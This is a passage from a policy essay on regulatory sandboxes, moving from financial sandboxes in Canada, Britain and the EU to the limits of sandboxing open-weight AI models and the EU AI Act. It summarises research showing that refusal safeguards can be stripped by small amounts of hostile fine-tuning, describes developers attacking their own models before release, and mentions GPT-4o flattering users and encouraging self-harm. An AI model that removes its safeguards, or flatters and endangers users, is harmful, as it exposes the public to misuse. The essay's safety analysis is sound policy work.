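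These two cases suggest that companies gain from shopping for a regulator when the benefits extend across state borders. Arizona's relief stopped at the state border and attracted almost nobody, whereas a national bank charter has advantages in other states too. Canada dealt with the problem by basing its limits on crypto purchases on where the customer lives, so Wealthsimple would gain nothing by moving its head office from Toronto to Calgary. Foreign platforms have to accept Canadian terms to reach Canadian customers, and Coinbase obtained a Canadian licence in 2024.

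Allen's essay gives no example of a firm that relocated to enter a more lenient sandbox. Its closest example is another scholar's observation that former tax havens were adopting loose financial rules to attract crypto businesses. Those businesses were choosing a country's whole legal system, of which a sandbox was at most a small part.

The lack of cases is weak reassurance, because few people have looked for them. *Is There Enough Sand in the Sandbox?* (2025), a study of financial sandboxes in the European Union, says that nobody has made a genuine effort to evaluate their effectiveness. A firm that chooses its first location partly for the sandbox also wouldn't show up as a relocation, since it never moves. And a threat to leave can weaken the rules even if no firm moves. Allen notes that AI companies already warn governments that regulation will make entrepreneurs "leave the state".

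### A sandbox across borders

Regulators could run tests together to keep firms from playing them off against each other. The FCA helped set up the Global Financial Innovation Network in 2019 partly for this purpose. The FCA had hoped for a single global sandbox, but settled for coordinating tests that each national regulator would approve separately.

Applications opened in October 2020, and an applicant had to meet the entry criteria of every country in which it wanted to test. Allen, writing in 2025, reports that nine of the 38 applicants passed the assessment and two reached a live test, and that no second cohort had followed.

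A firm in joint testing has to satisfy every regulator at once, so it cannot pick the most lenient one and must meet the strictest requirement on each point. But only about one applicant in 20 ended up testing anything. The figures do not show how many of the others had poor products and how many could not manage several sets of paperwork, so they are better evidence that joint testing is hard to organise than that it protects consumers.

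Allen had also predicted that regulators would keep what they learned to themselves. A regulator that wants its own country's firms to succeed has a reason not to tell a foreign counterpart how those firms' technology works, in case the counterpart helps a competitor. The network also admitted only regulators committed to supporting financial innovation, which in Allen's view left out sceptics who might have asked harder questions. The fall from 38 applicants to two is consistent with poor cooperation but does not prove it.

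### Admission as a selling point

Investors may have taken admission to the FCA's sandbox as an endorsement, which would explain some of the money its firms raised. In *The Sandbox Paradox*, a study for the free-market Mercatus Center, Knight and Mitchell argue that when a government visibly helps some products, consumers as well as investors find it harder to tell which are reliable and which survive because of the help.

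Canada's licensed crypto platforms could advertise their licences, and at least one executive thought this helped. In The Logic's *Crypto has a reputation for being hostile to regulation in Canada*, Binns of Netcoins, a Wealthsimple competitor, said that any investor would prefer a licensed platform to an unlicensed one "just for peace of mind". That preference is reasonable, since licensed platforms had to protect their customers' coins, but customers would be wrong to think that the regulator had also judged the coins to be a sensible purchase.

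Regulators try to prevent the mistake with disclaimers. The Canadian regulators went further than the FCA's warning to applicants by writing the disclaimers into the order. Wealthsimple must state prominently, in the document that describes each stablecoin, that no Canadian securities regulator "has evaluated or endorsed" the coins or the contracts. If it uses the word "stablecoin" in an advertisement aimed at Canadians, it must add that the coin may not keep a stable value. The second requirement is better designed because it puts the warning next to the claim that might mislead, whereas the first puts it in a document that many customers will never open.

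Nobody seems to have tested whether either kind of disclaimer works. A regulator could find out cheaply by asking a few hundred customers what they think the licence means.

### Privilege over competitors

Relief from a rule is worth more to a firm when its competitors still have to follow it. Knight and Mitchell support sandboxes in general, but they call this advantage a regulatory privilege and warn that it may lead to officials and firms trading favours.

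Wealthsimple's first year shows how large the privilege can be. The regulators authorised it in August 2020 and did not authorise a second crypto platform, Coinberry, until 19 August 2021, so Wealthsimple was the only authorised platform for a year. It was probably easier to approve because it already owned registered investment businesses, so favouritism need not explain the gap. But the firm with the best lawyers and the longest relationship with its regulators still got a year's start on everyone else.

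The advantage may continue. In November 2026 the regulators allowed Wealthsimple to offer stablecoins that had not filed paperwork with them, provided that a Canadian financial institution issued the coins. *Securities regulators just gave a Wealthsimple-backed stablecoin a major leg up* (Brownell, 2026) reports that the first coin to benefit was CADD, whose backers include Wealthsimple. This could be a sensible retreat by securities regulators now that federal rules for stablecoins are on the way, but it is still a decision about one company's exemption that favours a product in which the company has a stake.

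A regulator's selection criteria can favour strong firms even if every official is impartial. Brazil's central bank planned to admit up to ten projects to the first cycle of its sandbox. It judged them on their maturity, their novelty, the size of the risks, and the applicant's technical capacity, operations and governance. These are reasonable criteria for protecting customers, but an established company will usually score better on most of them than a small competitor, which is the kind of firm a sandbox is supposed to help. Over many cycles, such a process could concentrate the market, even though greater competition was one of the bank's stated priorities. The selection rules alone don't show whether this happened. In Britain, where start-ups were the most common participants, the FCA's criteria seem to have had no such effect.

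Regulatory capture is harder to detect from outside, and the Canadian evidence is mixed. Regulators renewed the exemptions each time and tolerated stablecoin trading that they had said was not allowed, but they also tightened the terms in 2023 and pursued platforms that stayed unregistered. Regulators can also be slow to recognise a new kind of risk without having been captured.

Knight and Mitchell would reduce the privilege by admitting every firm that meets clear, published criteria, on the same terms. They would also let industry groups manage entry for their members, keep tests no longer than necessary, publish detailed findings, and make clear that regulators hold nothing against firms that stay out. Allen reasonably objects to using industry groups, because a regulator learns about a technology by working closely with the firm that builds it and learns very little by giving a trade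 association a blanket exemption. Wide admission makes a sandbox fairer but also closer to ordinary deregulation, and a regulator with a small staff cannot admit firms widely and supervise them closely.

### Which designs kept relief temporary

The Canadian relief lasted even though every Wealthsimple order had an expiry date. The dates put pressure on the firm, which could apply again, but not on the regulators, who had no deadline for writing a general rule. Malaysia's central bank avoided this by changing its identity-check rule for all remittance providers after WorldRemit's test, so the company did not need further relief. Sarro suggests that other countries decide in advance when regulators must replace individual waivers with general rules.

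A sandbox's size matters too, because a regulator will let a firm's permission expire only if it can bear the consequences. Refusing to renew Wealthsimple's order in 2025 would have shut a platform where customers kept their savings, whereas an FCA test with a few hundred customers can end without much disruption. Australia limits both how much each retail client may put in and the firm's total exposure, but the published cap in Wealthsimple's first order applied only to each customer. A platform can stay within a per-customer cap and still sign up so many customers that it becomes too large to close.

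The effect of delay also differs. In the FCA's sandbox, a restricted licence stays restricted until the regulator acts, so delay hurts the firm. In Canada, the platforms kept trading under each new order while the general rules were still unwritten, and delay did them little harm apart from legal fees.

These comparisons cover only a few programmes, which differ in many other ways. Crypto was also growing unusually fast, and regulators in most countries struggled with it. The record may also be skewed, because Canadian regulators publish their exemption orders, so anyone can count the renewals, while a firm that misused a short, confidential test would be much harder to find.

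Although the Canadian exemptions were long, the regulators stayed in control. The regulators can amend Wealthsimple's order by giving the company written notice, and it can trade only while it has their permission. But once a developer has published a model's weights, people can keep using them without the developer needing further permission.

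## Which limits still work once model weights are published?

A regulator who runs a sandbox relies on six limits: a cap on users, an end date, monitoring, the power to suspend the test, compensation for people it harms, and a planned exit. All six work while a developer hosts an AI model, because every request passes through the developer's servers and the regulator can order the developer to stop answering. Most fail once the weights are published and people can run their own copies.

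| Limit | While the developer hosts the model | After anyone can download the weights |
|---|---|---|
| User cap | The developer stops opening accounts | No cap; a download counter does not count users |
| End date | Access ends for everyone on the agreed day | Copies keep running |
| Monitoring | The developer can keep and search records of use | Only indirect signs, such as altered copies on public sites |
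| Suspension | Takes effect for every user at once | Removing the file slows its spread but leaves existing copies |
| Compensation | The regulator can estimate the largest loss and check that the developer could pay | Nobody can estimate the largest loss, and victims may not know which model harmed them |
| Exit | The developer can comply, obtain a rule change, stop, or publish | The developer can no longer stop, but can withhold later versions |

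### Caps, records and compensation

A host can enforce a cap of 1,000 accounts by refusing to open more, and an end date by closing them all. Both limits still work if users can fine-tune the model, provided they do so on the host's servers. Thinking Machines, which sells such a service, accepts in *A Safe Path to Open Weights* that fine-tuning gives users more scope for misuse than ordinary hosted access, but points out that the provider can still monitor users and cut them off.

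A developer that publishes its model's weights can set limits only through a licence. Özcan and colleagues doubt that licences do much. They note that Meta's terms prohibited military use, yet people allegedly used its models for Chinese military purposes.

Monitoring is much less reliable once weights are published. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, by the safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, suggests that developers look for misuse of similar hosted models, check altered copies on public sites, and share incident reports. A developer can also hide an identifying mark in the weights to help investigators trace a copy, although a determined user can remove it. These methods could show a regulator that a type of abuse exists, but not how common it is, because nobody knows how many people use the model.

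Compensation depends on knowing in advance how much a test could cost, and Australia's caps give the regulator that figure. Once the weights are published, a developer could still set money aside, but nobody could work out how much would be enough. The victim may also never have used the model. For example, someone who loses money to a caller with a cloned voice will probably never learn which model the caller used.

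Concordia AI and Z.AI leave open the question of who should be responsible for harm when a stranger has modified the model. The EU's guidance partly answers this, since anyone who changes a general-purpose model significantly enough legally becomes its provider. That rule helps against companies that can be identified, but much less against anonymous fraudsters.

A developer that hosts its model can wait for test results before deciding whether to stop or publish the weights. Z.AI did this with GLM-5.3 in 2026. Vetted security partners tested the model first, other users then got hosted access, and Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations.

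### Withdrawn models that stayed in circulation

In April 2024, Microsoft researchers released a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had missed the company's required test for toxic output. Few regulators could have acted faster, but according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn't Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and put copies on GitHub and Hugging Face, two sites where developers share software and models.

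In 2025, Microsoft withdrew another system, VibeVoice, which turns text into realistic speech. The company removed the code on 5 September, less than two weeks after release. Microsoft (2025) explained on the project's page that people had used the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". The day before the removal, a user had uploaded a copy of the largest version, and *vibevoice-models*, a collection on Hugging Face, still distributes it under the permissive licence that Microsoft had chosen. According to the collection's description, the copies keep Microsoft's protections, including a spoken disclaimer, a hidden watermark and a log of requests. The disclaimer and watermark can be distributed with the model, but the log is useful to Microsoft only if the model runs on its servers.

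In the third case, giving notice made the withdrawal less effective. Civitai, a site for sharing image models, announced in May 2025 that it would ban models designed to recreate the likeness of real people. Payment companies had pressured it because people were using such models to make pornography without the subjects' consent. Civitai gave uploaders a short period before removal, during which users organised to save the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that more than 5,000 of them reappeared on Hugging Face. In a financial sandbox, a notice period protects customers while a firm winds down, but here it gave people time to make copies.

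Taking a model down still helps a little. Stopping downloads slows its spread, and a developer can make the old version obsolete by releasing a safer one, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems*.

A developer can fix a faulty model much more easily when it hosts the model itself. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version for everyone. Stephen Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. OpenAI released that open-weight model later the same year, and people were downloading it more than three million times a month. If gpt-oss-120b had the same fault, OpenAI could publish a correction but could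 not make anyone install it.

### What 50,000 downloads change

In this example with invented numbers, a developer hosts a medical-advice model for 1,000 users, and the regulator ends the test after three months. Total use cannot exceed 3,000 user-months, where a user-month is one person using the model for one month. If a hidden flaw seriously harms one person per 1,000 user-months, the test will harm about three people. If somebody notices the flaw after one month and the developer stops the test, the expected number falls to one.

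Now the developer publishes the same model, and 50,000 people download it and use it themselves. The flaw harms about 50 people a month, or 150 by the end of the third month, when the developer discovers it and publishes a correction. Only 60% of users install the correction, so the other 20,000 copies continue to harm about 20 people a month, with no set end date.

The regulator could calculate the worst case for the hosted test before it began, but not for the published model. Even the number of downloads is a poor measure of use, since some people never open the file and others run it for a whole company or pass it on.

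Whether a developer can shut a model down after release affects how long it should wait for better evidence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the model is dangerous in a way nobody has noticed, and that releasing a safe model brings benefits worth 100 units. Another three months of testing would catch the danger in 80% of cases but reduce those benefits by 5 units. If the model turns out to be dangerous after release, a developer that hosts it can shut it down and limit the loss to 30 units, but one that has published the weights cannot, and the loss is 600 units.

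| | Expected value of releasing now | Expected value of waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | 87 | 84.9 |
| Published weights | 30 | 73.5 |

Waiting for extra testing is better if *p* × *s* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *d*, where *p* is the chance that the model is dangerous, *s* is the share of dangerous models that the testing would catch, *L* is the loss from releasing a dangerous model, and *d* is the loss from delaying a safe one. For the hosted model, the left side is 2.4 and the right side is 4.5, so the developer should release it and monitor it. For the published weights, the left side is 48 and the right side is still 4.5, so the developer should wait.

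The result also depends on how well the testing detects dangerous models. If three more months would catch only 5% of them, the left side falls to 3 and waiting is no longer worthwhile, even for published weights. A sandbox with 1,000 ordinary users might be that bad at detecting misuse, because criminals are unlikely to volunteer for a supervised test. To learn what criminals could do with a published model, testers have to imitate them.

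### How long safeguards last

Developers protect hosted models partly with separate programs that screen requests and answers. Anyone who runs their own copy can omit those programs. The remaining protections are inside the weights, chiefly refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Refusal training is enough to stop most people from getting harmful answers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, and that the concern is highly motivated attackers.

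Researchers measure a safeguard's durability by how much hostile fine-tuning it survives, often counted in steps. Each step adjusts the weights slightly after the model processes a small batch of examples. Teams that design defences often report that they withstand thousands of examples or more, but according to Casper and colleagues, the best last only several hundred steps when other teams attack them. Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

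Other estimates are lower still. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites research in which fewer than 100 examples reversed the protections, and the UK AI Security Institute wrote that dozens of examples could do it within minutes. These studies used different models and measures, but none found a safeguard that would delay a competent attacker for long. Designers' results also differ from other teams' results, which suggests that a regulator should not rely on a developer's own durability figure.

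Newer models seem no better protected. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that safeguards were little obstacle when British government testers gave leading open models a series of hacking tasks in 2026. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few tasks, but the testers easily got past the refusals.

Hosted models share some of this weakness. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers undermined the safety training of a closed OpenAI model through the company's own fine-tuning service, for less than $0.20. The paper concludes that restricting open weights deals with only one route to the problem, which is a fair objection to treating hosting as safe. But a host can check customers' fine-tuning data, close their accounts, and fix the weakness for everyone, none of which a developer can do for copies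 it has given away.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model

Refusal training teaches a model not to share dangerous knowledge but leaves that knowledge in place. Removing dangerous material from the training data is more durable because the model never learns it.

The most detailed public test is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a collaboration between the research group EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The team trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or fragments of words). They trained one model on all the data and, for others, removed documents related to biological threats. A keyword list flagged suspicious documents, and in some versions a small AI classifier then reviewed part of them. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

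The team measured dangerous knowledge with a standard set of multiple-choice questions on biology related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. The filtered models did much worse on these questions than the unfiltered one and about as well on unrelated subjects. The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material with 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this fine-tuning as models with the best safeguards added after training. Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly undid those later safeguards but did not restore the filtered knowledge.

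O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is not many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone able to run it could probably run it for longer. They think good training material may be the real obstacle, since the dataset and tests they used cost more than $200,000 to make. Truly dangerous material should be harder to assemble, but nobody has measured how much harder.

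Filtering also does not stop a model from using information that someone gives it. The filtered models answered well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. An additional safeguard helped, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. The researchers add that a model used this way may not help an attacker much, because a person who can find the passage can read it. The model could still help if it understands the passage better than the person does.

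Filtering training data seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general behaviour. Some teams filtered out toxic text, but their models still did not reliably resist misuse, perhaps because being abusive requires no rare facts. Hacking is a harder case than either, because the same knowledge helps people defend computers.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company cut several biology datasets roughly in half before training, but the model did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar model trained without that cut. Halving the material is much weaker than removing it, so the two results need not conflict. They suggest that a regulator should ask how much a developer filtered out and what the model still knows, because a developer could describe either approach as filtering.

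*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) refines the method by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents, so the model loses less useful knowledge. The filtering became more effective as models grew, and it withstood hostile fine-tuning ten times better than a leading technique for removing knowledge from a trained model. *DETER* (2026) combines filtering with training that steers a model away from a subject. The combination worked better than the extra training alone, but the tests used ordinary medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, and the largest model had about one billion weights.

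All these models are small. Z.AI has released an open model with a trillion weights, about 145 times as many as the models in *Deep Ignorance*. A more capable model might also work out some of what the filter removed. Testing filters at full scale would be expensive, and developers earn little from models they give away. Hedlin suggests that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to American developers whose open models meet standards of performance and safety, and that money could pay for some of the testing.

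### Developers that attacked their own models

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out what a skilled attacker could turn it into. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe this work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed the attacker had strong technical skills and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build such a model from scratch. Acting as this attacker and using OpenAI's own training methods, they removed almost all of the model's refusals and then tried to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

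The altered model generally did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged below its "High" risk threshold. In biology, a model crosses that threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The altered model beat o3 by one point on one of four biology tests and did worse on the others. The two models scored about the same on average in separate tests by SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks. In simulated attacks on computer networks, no model succeeded without hints.

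OpenAI also asked whether its release would add much to what people could already download. On most biology tests, another open model already scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that an internal safety group reviewed the first set of results and agreed that the model had not reached the "High" threshold, after which OpenAI published it.

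This was an unusually thorough test, and several of its weaknesses could have made it overstate the risk added by releasing the model. For example, the team did not give rival models the same hostile training, so it probably underestimated what people could already do with them. Other weaknesses could have made the test understate the risk. An attacker might have better data or tools, and most of the biology tests used harmless questions in place of dangerous tasks. OpenAI designed the attack, judged the results and decided on the release, although it consulted outsiders.

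Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported such tests before release. Thinking Machines has since reported them for Inkling, an open model it released in July 2026. The company made versions that complied with harmful requests and found that they offered no more help with weapons or hacking than existing open models. Four outside organisations also tested Inkling, including FAR.AI, which looked for dangerous abilities, and Apollo Research, which looked for signs that the model would deceive or sabotage its users.

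Tests like these go out of date quickly. In 2025 no model in OpenAI's study succeeded at the simulated network attacks without help. By July 2026 GLM-5.2, an open model, got about as far through the British testers' 32-step attack on a simulated company as Claude Opus 4.5, a leading closed model of late 2025. There is also no agreed way to run the tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a summary of expert opinion, finds it still unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously under realistic tampering. A sandbox could help here, because the model stays on the developer's servers while outsiders attack it.

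### When similar weights are already public

OpenAI and Thinking Machines both justified their releases partly on the basis of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what people can already do. If attackers can download an equally capable model today, withholding another one protects nobody and deprives researchers and small companies of a useful tool.

In the invented example, the marginal-risk argument can reverse the case for waiting. Suppose a similar model is already public, so publishing this one would cause only 5% of the 600-unit loss, or 30 units. That is the same loss as for the hosted model, and waiting is no longer worthwhile. But the benefits probably shrink too, because people can already use the similar model. If the benefits and the losses from delay also fall to 5%, waiting is better again, though much less is at stake. A developer that relies on marginal risk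 should therefore explain what its model offers that existing ones do not, such as better support for a neglected language.

The comparison also has to cover ease of use and cost as well as ability. Thinking Machines considered whether Inkling would make harmful abilities easier to use, even if it did not improve them. The UK AI Security Institute found that Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro both reliably solved a hacking task that cost $12.50 with Claude and $0.28 with DeepSeek at the developers' advertised prices. An attacker who can afford about 45 times as many attempts is more dangerous, even if each attempt is no more skilled.

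Small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of ten releases makes attackers 5% more effective than the one before, together they make attackers 63% more effective. The baseline can only rise, because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, and each developer can cite the last one's release to justify its own. Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their own study and recommend also judging a model's absolute risk. Low marginal risk is therefore a good reason to publish a model well behind those already available, but a poor reason to publish one ahead of them.

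### What outsiders can find

Supporters of publication also argue that thousands of outsiders will find flaws that a developer and a few invited testers miss. Research on safeguards supports them. Thinking Machines notes that scientists needed direct access to open weights to learn how shallow refusal training is.

Outsiders can find some faults without the weights, as they did with GPT-4o, but other faults show only when someone examines or alters the model's internals. A developer could give selected researchers full access before publication, although far more people examine a public model. Attackers can also study open models, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that this may help them find weaknesses in similar closed models.

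In the invented example, publication would probably reveal the flaw sooner than a test with 1,000 users. If outsiders found it in one month instead of three, about 100 fewer people would be harmed before the correction. The 20,000 people who never installed the correction would still be at risk. Faster discovery therefore helps most when users want the correction, as they would with a model that gives bad medical advice.

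### Harms that still pass through a regulated service

A model on a private computer cannot by itself make a virus or empty a bank account. Someone planning a biological attack may need to order DNA, and the companies that make it can check the sequences. A fraudster has to move money through a bank or payment company. Civitai banned its models because payment companies had leverage over it, but this did not stop users from moving them elsewhere.

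Regulators also have some control over the largest open models, because running them takes expensive hardware and considerable expertise. Many people will therefore use them through a cloud company, which can check its customers and refuse some of them. But a skilled team can remove a model's safeguards once and share the result with people who could not have done it themselves. Hacking is the hardest misuse to limit, because an attacker may need little more than a computer and an internet connection. Protection then depends on whether the owners of vulnerable systems repair them in time.

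Sandbox limits also work for an organisation that uses an open model to serve other people. If a hospital runs a downloaded model to summarise patients' records, a regulator can cap the number of patients, require the hospital to keep records and carry insurance, and order it to switch off its own copy, all without recalling the weights. The test would show whether this use is safe in that hospital, but it would not make the model safer for anyone else who has downloaded it.

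## What do today's AI sandboxes offer a developer of open models?

Because a sandbox can relax only existing rules, a developer who wants to publish model weights needs to know which rule each programme would relax and whether it admits models or only products built with them. The European Union has the most to examine because its AI Act regulates both models and products. The American and British programmes deal almost entirely with products.

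### Supervised testing under the AI Act

The Act regulates AI systems according to their risks and general-purpose AI models according to their capabilities, as the European Parliamentary Research Service explains in *AI Act* (2025). A system is something people use, such as a chatbot or a program that ranks job applicants. A general-purpose model is a component that can do many tasks and that other companies can build into their own systems. A developer who uploads weights has supplied a model, while a company that downloads them, adds an interface and sells the result to hospitals has supplied a system.

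Article 57 of the AI Act creates sandboxes for AI systems. Under its amended text (ai-act-law.eu, *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes*), a firm can develop, train and test an innovative AI system under supervision for a limited time before putting it on the market. The firm and a national authority agree a plan, which may include tests in real-world conditions. The authority advises the firm on how to meet the Act's requirements and writes an exit report on the results at the end.

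Firms that keep to their sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith face no fines. The exemption also covers fines under other laws, such as data protection law, if the regulators responsible for those laws took an active part and gave guidance. Firms remain liable for any damage the test does to other people.

A company updating an existing product cannot be sure from the text alone that it has the same protection as a newcomer. The sentence on liability covers "providers and prospective providers", but the sentence on fines mentions only prospective providers, which are firms that have not yet put the system on the market.

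The authority can suspend a test, temporarily or permanently, if it finds a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights that cannot be effectively reduced. Suspension would stop a hosted system, but people could still run copies of published weights.

### Why a set of weights does not fit

National authorities run these sandboxes, but only the European Commission, through its AI Office, supervises general-purpose models. A national authority could therefore advise a developer about a chatbot, but it has no power over the developer's duties for the underlying model. It is also unclear whether a promise made in a national sandbox would stop the Commission from fining a model developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

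Article 58 requires the European Commission to write common rules for all the sandboxes. Its draft from late 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation* (2025), would admit only projects that concern an AI system that is not yet on the market or that the firm plans to modify substantially. A differently worded draft on Europalov, a Norwegian site that follows EU law, also describes sandboxes as places for testing AI systems.

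Suppose a French company has trained a model and runs its own chat assistant on it. The company could apply to test the assistant but, at least under the draft, not the weights alone. If it published the weights during the test, it would put the model on the market, and supervised testing under Article 57 is for products not yet on the market.

The draft offers a better route by letting a firm apply together with the companies that will use its system or with other relevant third parties. The developer of an open model could join a start-up that is building a hospital triage tool on it. Both have a reason to do so, because the Act requires anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's maker on what information and technical help to provide. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.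 A joint test could show what a hospital supplier needs to know about a model it downloaded, but it would provide little information about the thousands of other people who downloaded the model.

### What the draft rules would mean in practice

Small firms would take part for free, apart from exceptional costs, while larger ones might pay a fee. The authority would have three months to decide on an application, and rejected firms could appeal, which the FCA does not allow. Officials would judge projects on the need for a sandbox, potential for regulatory learning, public benefit, novelty, and "maturity and economic viability". A university or non-profit that plans to give its model away may struggle to meet that last criterion.

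Every plan would need an end date, but the draft sets no maximum length, and the firm and the authority could extend a test whenever they agreed that this was justified. Canada's crypto exemptions show the danger of such extensions, though it is smaller here because a firm in an EU sandbox must still obey the Act and is exempt only from fines.

Under the draft, too, leaving a sandbox is not official approval. Article 57 allows the full exit report to be published only if both the authority and the firm agree, although the draft would let the authority publish key findings that are not confidential. People who download a model may therefore learn that its developer took part in a sandbox without being able to read what the test found.

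The Act's common rules for sandboxes were late. They were still in draft in March, when the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2026) commented on them, and the European Parliamentary Research Service noted in *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) that the Commission had not adopted them by April. The same briefing predicted that authorities would have uneven resources, and it raised the same concern as Ahern, that providers might choose the most lenient sandbox. Common rules are the Act's main defence against this.

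### The Digital Omnibus: a later deadline and an optional EU sandbox

The Act originally gave member states until 2 August 2026 to open their sandboxes. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation meant to simplify the Act, moved that deadline to 2 August 2027, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The European Parliament voted 423 to 57 for the regulation, with 174 abstentions, according to its *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. The Council, which represents national governments, gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness. The regulation appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, and took effect only days before the old deadline.

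The regulation also postponed the rules that give firms the strongest reason to join. Obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now begin on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products on 2 August 2028. A sandbox that opens on the last permitted day will have four months to help firms prepare for the first date. Until then, its protection from fines will cover little, and it will work mainly as an advice service.

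The duties on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). Developers of open models therefore became subject to enforcement a year before any country has to offer a sandbox.

Under the new Article 57(3a), the AI Office "may" set up its own sandbox for the whole EU, but the adopted text gives no date. The Commission's original proposal had it opening in 2028, according to the law firm CMS's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). If the office sets it up, small and medium-sized firms will have priority.

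The EU-level sandbox would come closer to serving model developers than the national ones, because the office that supervises those developers would run it. But it too is for systems. It would cover systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except in areas such as medical devices and law enforcement. It would also cover AI within the largest online platforms and search engines. The French company's chat assistant would qualify. A start-up that built a similar assistant on the French company's published weights would normally have to go to its national authority instead, because it didn't develop the model.

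### Open-source exemptions

The AI Act permanently eases some rules for people who publish model weights, but it does so in the law itself, without a sandbox.

Providers of general-purpose models normally have to write technical documentation for regulators and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 removes both duties for a model under a free and open-source licence if the developer also publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The licence has to let people use, modify and share the model. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models rule out licences that permit only research or non-commercial use, and those that exclude companies above a certain number of users. Some well-known "open" models don't meet these conditions. Developers of models that do must still have a policy for complying with copyright law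 and publish a summary of the training data.

The Act separately exempts open-source AI systems, except those that are high-risk, involve banned practices, or have transparency duties, such as chatbots that must tell people they are talking to a machine.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", meaning risk that comes from the most capable models and could spread widely through society. The Act presumes such risk when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. A developer that reaches the threshold, even one that publishes its weights, has two weeks to notify the Commission, so it may well have to do so before release. It must then test the model, including by attacking it, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

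The structure is sensible because the relief stops at the point where a mistaken release could do the most damage. But the amount of computing used in training is only a rough guide to danger. Developers have been getting more capability out of the same amount of computing, so a model below the threshold today can do things that once required a model above it. The Commission can correct for this by designating models, but only if somebody examines them in time.

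The Commission can demand access to a model to evaluate it, and it can require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A recall does little once the weights are public, so the power to demand access matters more, provided the Commission uses it before publication. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, and it also has to handle closed models.

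### A new ban that reaches some publishers

Since 2 December 2026, the Digital Omnibus has also banned anyone from putting on the EU market an AI system intended to produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban extends to systems not intended for this if such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result and the provider has not taken reasonable precautions. The open-source exemption does not cover banned practices, so the ban can apply to a freely available image generator.

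The regulation's preamble makes some allowance for open releases. When people get around the safeguards, the provider has to take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it distributed the system, and the preamble explicitly mentions open-source releases. Providers that keep control through a website or platform are expected to do more, such as following up on reports of misuse.

The preamble's test for safeguards also includes whether they withstand foreseeable tricks that need no "significant technical modification". The ban's effect on open models will depend largely on whether fine-tuning counts as such a modification. If it does, a developer could satisfy the law with safeguards that a competent user can remove in minutes. Otherwise, few open image models could comply, because built-in safeguards have survived hostile training poorly. A developer could also argue that a bare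 set of weights is a model and not yet a system, which would put it outside the ban.

A sandbox could help a developer test whether its safeguards meet this rule while the model is still on the developer's servers. It could not exempt the release from the ban, which applies once the system goes on the market, when the supervised test is over.

### The Council's recommendation

On 4 December 2026 the EU's member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes in all fields, including AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that sandboxes can include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. The Council wants governments to set clear conditions on who may enter, who is liable and how a product reaches the market after the test. It also wants procedures for ending experiments that fail or could cause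 harm, and joint guidance on evaluating the results.

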